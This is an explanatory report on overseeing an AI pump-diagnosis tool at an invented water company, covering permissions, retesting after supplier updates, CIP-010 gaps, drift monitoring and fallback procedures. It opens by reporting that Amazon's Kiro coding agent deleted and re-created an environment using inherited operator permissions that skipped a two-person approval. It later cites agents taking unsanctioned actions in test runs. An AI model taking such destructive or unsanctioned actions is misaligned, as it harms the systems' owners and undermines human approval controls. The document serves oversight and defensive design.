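### The AWS outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times. The newspaper's unnamed sources blamed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* recounts that AWS engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it decided to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on.

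Amazon disputes this account. It attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving AI tools. According to The Decoder, Amazon replied that this incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service, and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

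Amazon disputes the cause, but the two accounts are partly compatible. An agent may have chosen a destructive action, and a person may have given it the access to carry it out. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but that it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected. If so, the approval rule existed, but the software didn't enforce it on the route the agent took.

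Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, and that is a reason to restrict the permissions. But it doesn't show how likely an agent is to choose such an action. An engineer asked to fix a small fault would rarely start by deleting everything. Nobody has published how often agents do, so Amazon's statement that it has seen no difference is hard to check.

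Amazon has since put "numerous safeguards" in place, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. For the water company, the most useful precaution is to give the tool its own account, with only the permissions in its action envelope, so that it never inherits those of the engineer who started it. Testers can check this by logging in as the most senior engineer, starting the tool, and having it try to stop a test pump that isn't on its list. They should then have it try to stop a listed pump without approval. Both commands should fail, even though the engineer could have sent either by hand.

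## Keeping the evidence valid after updates and changes to the plant

A tool with the right permissions can still change overnight if its supplier replaces the model behind it. The invented water company's evidence all describes the tool, the pumps and the staff as they were during the tests. The company's claim about harmful switches already lists events that cause it to lapse, such as a new model version, but the company also needs a rule for how much evidence to renew after each event.

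### What to retest after each change

The company can identify which test results each change could alter, then repeat those tests, starting with the one that takes the least effort. This is usually a *regression set*, a fixed collection of recorded cases with known answers that engineers run after every change. A new shadow trial takes the most effort.

| Change (invented) | Evidence it puts in doubt | What to repeat |
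|---|---|---|
| New layout of the approval screen | How many planted errors operators catch | Regression set, then planted errors |
| New prompt, alert threshold or search tool | Detection and false-alert rates | Regression set, then a replay of the last full year |
| Like-for-like sensor | Readings from that pump | A comparison with a hand-held meter |
| Different type of sensor | Every diagnosis that uses it | Shadow mode at those stations, since old records contain no such readings |
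| New pump model or altered pipework | Past faults and pressure calculations for the site | The calculations, then shadow mode at the site |
| Pumping at night to use cheap electricity | Results from the old pattern | Replay of similar periods, then shadow mode |
| New model version | All diagnoses and recommendations | Regression set, replay and a new shadow trial |
| New permission or data connection | Tests of what the tool can change | The attempted writes |
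| Operators who approve faster or visit sites less | The catch rate, and how many faults staff find unaided | Planted errors, then a week without the tool |

The change in the last row is easy to miss because nobody decides to make it. Following the system's advice can also alter the plant. If operators switch to standby pumps 142 times a year on that advice, the standby pumps run for longer and may wear in ways that the old records don't show.

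When the supplier releases a new model, the old version can keep advising while the new one runs in shadow mode. Suppose the new version repeats 133 of the year's 142 recommendations, drops nine and adds eight. Engineers can start by reviewing those 17 differences, although this won't reveal mistakes that both versions make. If the supplier releases a model every quarter, each version handles only about 36 alerts, enough to show that fewer than 8% of its recommendations are harmful. The company may therefore prefer one update a year.

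*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a model that predicts failures in graphics processors. A retrained version goes live only if a high enough share of its alerts on validation data are right. The developers set the alert threshold to maximise that share while catching a minimum proportion of failures. The water company would also need to set minimums for both the share of alerts that are right and the proportion of failures caught. In one month, the system raised 50 alerts across more than 10,000 processors, and engineers confirmed 40 of them.

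An agent that saves lessons from past cases can change without a supplier update. Du and colleagues propose letting such lessons take effect only after evaluation, expert review and approval, with a version number and a way to restore the previous version.

### How a supplier's update can bypass CIP-010

The company can retest only if it knows that something has changed. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, gives three examples of changes that may never enter a utility's change process: a vendor turns on a feature in a product that the utility approved two years ago, an employee connects an approved tool to a new data source, and a model update shifts the recommendation on an operator's screen.

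CIP-010 is the North American standard for configuration changes at electricity companies. The version now in force, CIP-010-4, requires owners to record a baseline for each covered system, including its installed software and version numbers, open network ports and security patches, and to authorise changes to that baseline. If a supplier hosts the AI model on its own servers and replaces it there, the model's advice can change without any change to the utility's baseline.

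The successor, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, drops the baseline but doesn't close this gap. Owners must authorise changes that "alter the behavior of one or more cyber security controls", such as network access, malware protection, event logging or passwords. A transformer diagnosis is not a security control, so this requirement still doesn't cover a remote update that changes only the diagnosis. It is more likely to cover a model that the utility installs on a covered computer, because the standard lists software updates among the changes that may alter a control. But the required checks are then about whether the security controls still work, so a model that had begun to miss half of all faults could pass them.

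CIP-010 is meant to prevent compromise of the grid's computers, so compliance with it shouldn't be treated as evidence about the AI system's advice. FERC, the US energy regulator, approved a new version of the standard in March 2026. Its order, *Virtualization Reliability Standards*, explains that the revisions accommodate virtual machines, which no longer stay on particular servers. The new version takes effect on 1 July 2028, with earlier adoption allowed, according to the *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards.

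NERC is considering a separate "100-series" of standards for cloud and third-party services, which could affect vendor contracts, according to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026). The standards might eventually cover remote models.

### What to put in the contract

CIP-010-5 requires owners to verify the source and integrity of new software where the supplier provides a way to do so, but it leaves the terms of purchase contracts out of scope. The buyer has to negotiate them. The invented company might ask for these:

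- **Notice.** The supplier gives 60 days' written notice of any change to the model, prompts, thresholds, connected tools or data sources, and describes the expected effect.
- **Version pinning.** The supplier keeps the named version running for at least 24 months, and changes it only after the company accepts a replacement in writing.
- **Right to refuse.** The company can decline an update or a new feature during that time without losing support.
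- **Side-by-side testing.** Both versions are available from the day of the notice.
- **Urgent fixes.** The supplier may apply a security fix at once but must report it the same day. The tool's advice stays hidden from operators until the fixed version passes the regression set.

Sixty days' notice is too short to complete a year-long shadow trial, so the right to pin a version matters more than notice. Pinning is harder to obtain when the supplier rents its language model from another company that retires old versions on its own schedule. The contract should name that model and specify what happens when it is retired. CISA suggests asking whether a vendor can run its product on the owner's premises or without a continuous connection, which would also stop remote updates.

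The company can check that the supplier is still running the pinned version by sending it the same 50 recorded cases every week. A predictive model should normally return identical scores each time, so any difference needs an explanation. An agent's answers vary even when the version stays the same, so the company would have to run each case several times and compare the share of correct answers from week to week, which is a weaker test.

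### Detecting drift when outcomes arrive late

*Drift* is a loss of accuracy over time caused by changes in the plant, the data or the model. Often nobody knows exactly when it started. A fitter may open a flagged pump within days, but a fault the model misses may stay hidden until the pump breaks down, perhaps ten weeks later. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its outcome the "blind period" and distinguishes three kinds of drift that can occur in it.

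If warmer river water raises every pump's temperature, a check on the inputs can detect the change. If the pumps age and faults become more common, the alert rate may rise. But if a new lubricant lets worn bearings run quietly, the same vibration reading no longer indicates the same bearing condition, and the readings may still look normal.

Solozobov tested indirect indicators on about 590,000 transactions from a fraud-detection dataset, with simulated delays of 30 to 180 days. The indicators detected drift in every test where the inputs changed, but missed it where only the meaning of the inputs changed. This limit is logical, so it applies to pumps as well as payments. Estimating accuracy from the tool's own confidence doesn't overcome it, because drift also makes the confidence unreliable, and the estimates then tend to be too high.

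The company therefore needs several signals.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Range and pattern of the inputs | Failed sensors, unfamiliar conditions | Familiar readings with a new meaning |
| Number of alerts | A sudden rise or fall | Lost true alerts among many false ones |
| Refusals and rollbacks | Advice that operators find wrong | Errors that operators no longer notice |
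| Inspection of random pumps with no alert | Missed faults | Misses that are still rare |

A fall in refusals can be as worrying as a rise. At the catch rates assumed earlier, operators refuse about 13% of recommendations, so they would approve a given 30 in a row only about 1.5% of the time. Such a run therefore suggests that they have stopped checking.

### A control chart for the water company's alerts

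A control chart plots a count over time, with limits that it should rarely cross if nothing has changed. CISA's example of monitoring a read-only maintenance tool uses this family of methods. The invented company gets 142 alerts a year, or 11.8 a month. If alerts arrive independently at a steady rate, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The usual limits are three standard deviations either side:

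11.8 ± 3 × √11.8 ≈ 1.5 and 22.2

| Limit | Alerts in a month | False signals if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 1 or fewer, or 23 or more | About one in 31 years |
| Warning | 5 or fewer, or 20 or more | About one in 2 years |

If the alert rate doubled, the count would cross the action limit in the first month about 58% of the time. The chart is much less effective for detecting missed faults. If the tool stopped finding real faults but kept raising its 104 false alerts a year, the average would fall only to 8.7 a month. The count would then cross the action limit in about 0.2% of months and the warning limit in 14%, so a warning would take seven months on average.

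Random inspections address this weakness better. If the tool misses all 40 faults a year and each takes ten weeks to cause a breakdown, about eight of the 200 pumps have a hidden fault at any time. Over a year, fitters who opened 50 pumps chosen at random from those with no alert would have an 86% chance of finding at least one hidden fault. With 20 inspections, the chance would be 54%.

As in the shadow trial, the company should count repeated alerts with the same cause as one alert. It should also calculate separate limits for summer and winter if the counts differ between those seasons.

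A drift signal is a reason to investigate before retraining. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) proposes checking a small number of true outcomes first. In its experiments, a continually adapting method made changes in 80% to 85% of the periods when the model was already safe enough. At the water company, retraining would also require another year in shadow mode, while opening five flagged pumps and five others would take far less time.

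Someone has to be responsible for the monitoring chart. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, counts 30 reports of gaps in skills and organisation but only ten attempts to address them. For missing outcomes, it counts 15 reports and eight attempts.

### When successful advice makes the tool look wrong

Suppose the company counts an alert as correct only if the pump later breaks down. If nobody acted on the alerts, the 38 faulty pumps would break down and 27% of the alerts would count as correct. Once engineers act on the alerts, perhaps only four of those pumps break down before they are repaired. The share of alerts counted as correct then falls to 3%, although the tool is as accurate as before.

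*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) analyses the same problem in a hospital model that predicts which patients will need readmission. Clinicians give high-risk patients more follow-up, which prevents some readmissions, so correct warnings look false. The model's low-risk predictions look better than they are. This can also happen with pumps if fitters visiting a station repair a fault that the tool missed and nobody records the miss.

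Retraining on such records can make the model underestimate or overestimate risk. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that a model trained on outcomes that intervention has improved can underestimate the true risk. At the water company, it would learn that the vibration of a failing bearing is harmless. But if fitters replace every bearing the tool flags and log each one as a fault, the model learns from its own false alerts and raises more of them. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) cites research that found false positives rose in this way when people relied heavily on a model's predictions.

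The best remedy is to record what the fitter found inside the pump, whether or not the pump broke down. The company should also mark every case where someone acted on an alert.

The randomised comparison of switching and inspection described earlier would also measure how much acting on alerts changes the outcome. Gower-Winter and Krempl's simplest formula for the number of cases needed in each group is

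*N* = 3.84 × (2*S* − *S*²) ÷ (2*D*²)

where *S* is the sum of the two outcome rates and *D* is the difference between them. For call-out rates of 12.5% and 25%, it gives 75. A comparison of that size would detect the difference only about half the time, which is why the 80% chance calculated earlier needed about 150 alerts in each group.

### Records and incident reports

If a switch goes wrong, an investigator has to reconstruct what the tool received, what it recommended and what people did. For pump 14, the records should include:

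- the same log of versions, inputs and tool calls as in the shadow trial, plus any lessons the agent had saved
- the recommendation exactly as it appeared on the operator's screen
- who approved it, when, and which reading they relied on
- the commands sent, and the account that sent them
- the flow and pressure afterwards, and the fitter's findings

Zhao and colleagues propose separating observed facts, each tied to a source and a time, from the tool's inferences. CISA recommends giving the AI an identity in the logs that is clearly distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. To test the records, the company can pick a switch made three months ago and ask an engineer who wasn't involved to reconstruct it from them in a day.

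Existing reporting routes cover only some AI failures. According to ReliabilityFirst's *Tech Talk with RF January 2026*, North American power companies report cyber incidents to CISA and to the E-ISAC, the electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and send separate forms to their regional body after a grid event. A bad recommendation that an operator refuses is probably neither a cyber incident nor a grid event. CISA points to a voluntary playbook for sharing information about AI cybersecurity incidents, but it doesn't cover ordinary wrong advice either.

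The supplier could collect these near misses. If 50 similar companies used the same version, they would receive a total of 7,100 recommendations a year. Collecting the 4,253 clean cases needed to support the water company's tolerance would then take about seven months instead of 30 years, provided the sites were comparable and each company judged its cases honestly.

Reports also need to include the number of cases in which nothing went wrong, because readers can't calculate a rate from an account of a single outage. An August 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, cited by Ampyx Cyber, makes this possible by disclosing that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cyber-testing runs.

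### Running without the tool

CISA advises owners to write the steps for bypassing or replacing an AI system into their existing safety and incident procedures. It also suggests training staff to check the AI's output by other means, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses. The water company's procedure could be a single page that names who can switch the tool off, which vibration alarms to make more sensitive, which stations need extra visits and who is available to make them. A drill in a busy week would show whether enough people are available.

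Switching the tool off adds little risk here. Staff miss ten faults a year without it and two with it, so a month without the tool adds about 0.7 missed faults. If one missed fault in 100 cuts off a district, that is one extra outage for every 150 months without the tool. The company can therefore suspend the tool whenever it doubts the evidence, as long as staff can still find 30 of the 40 faults unaided. The practice weeks without the tool provide a rough check on that figure.
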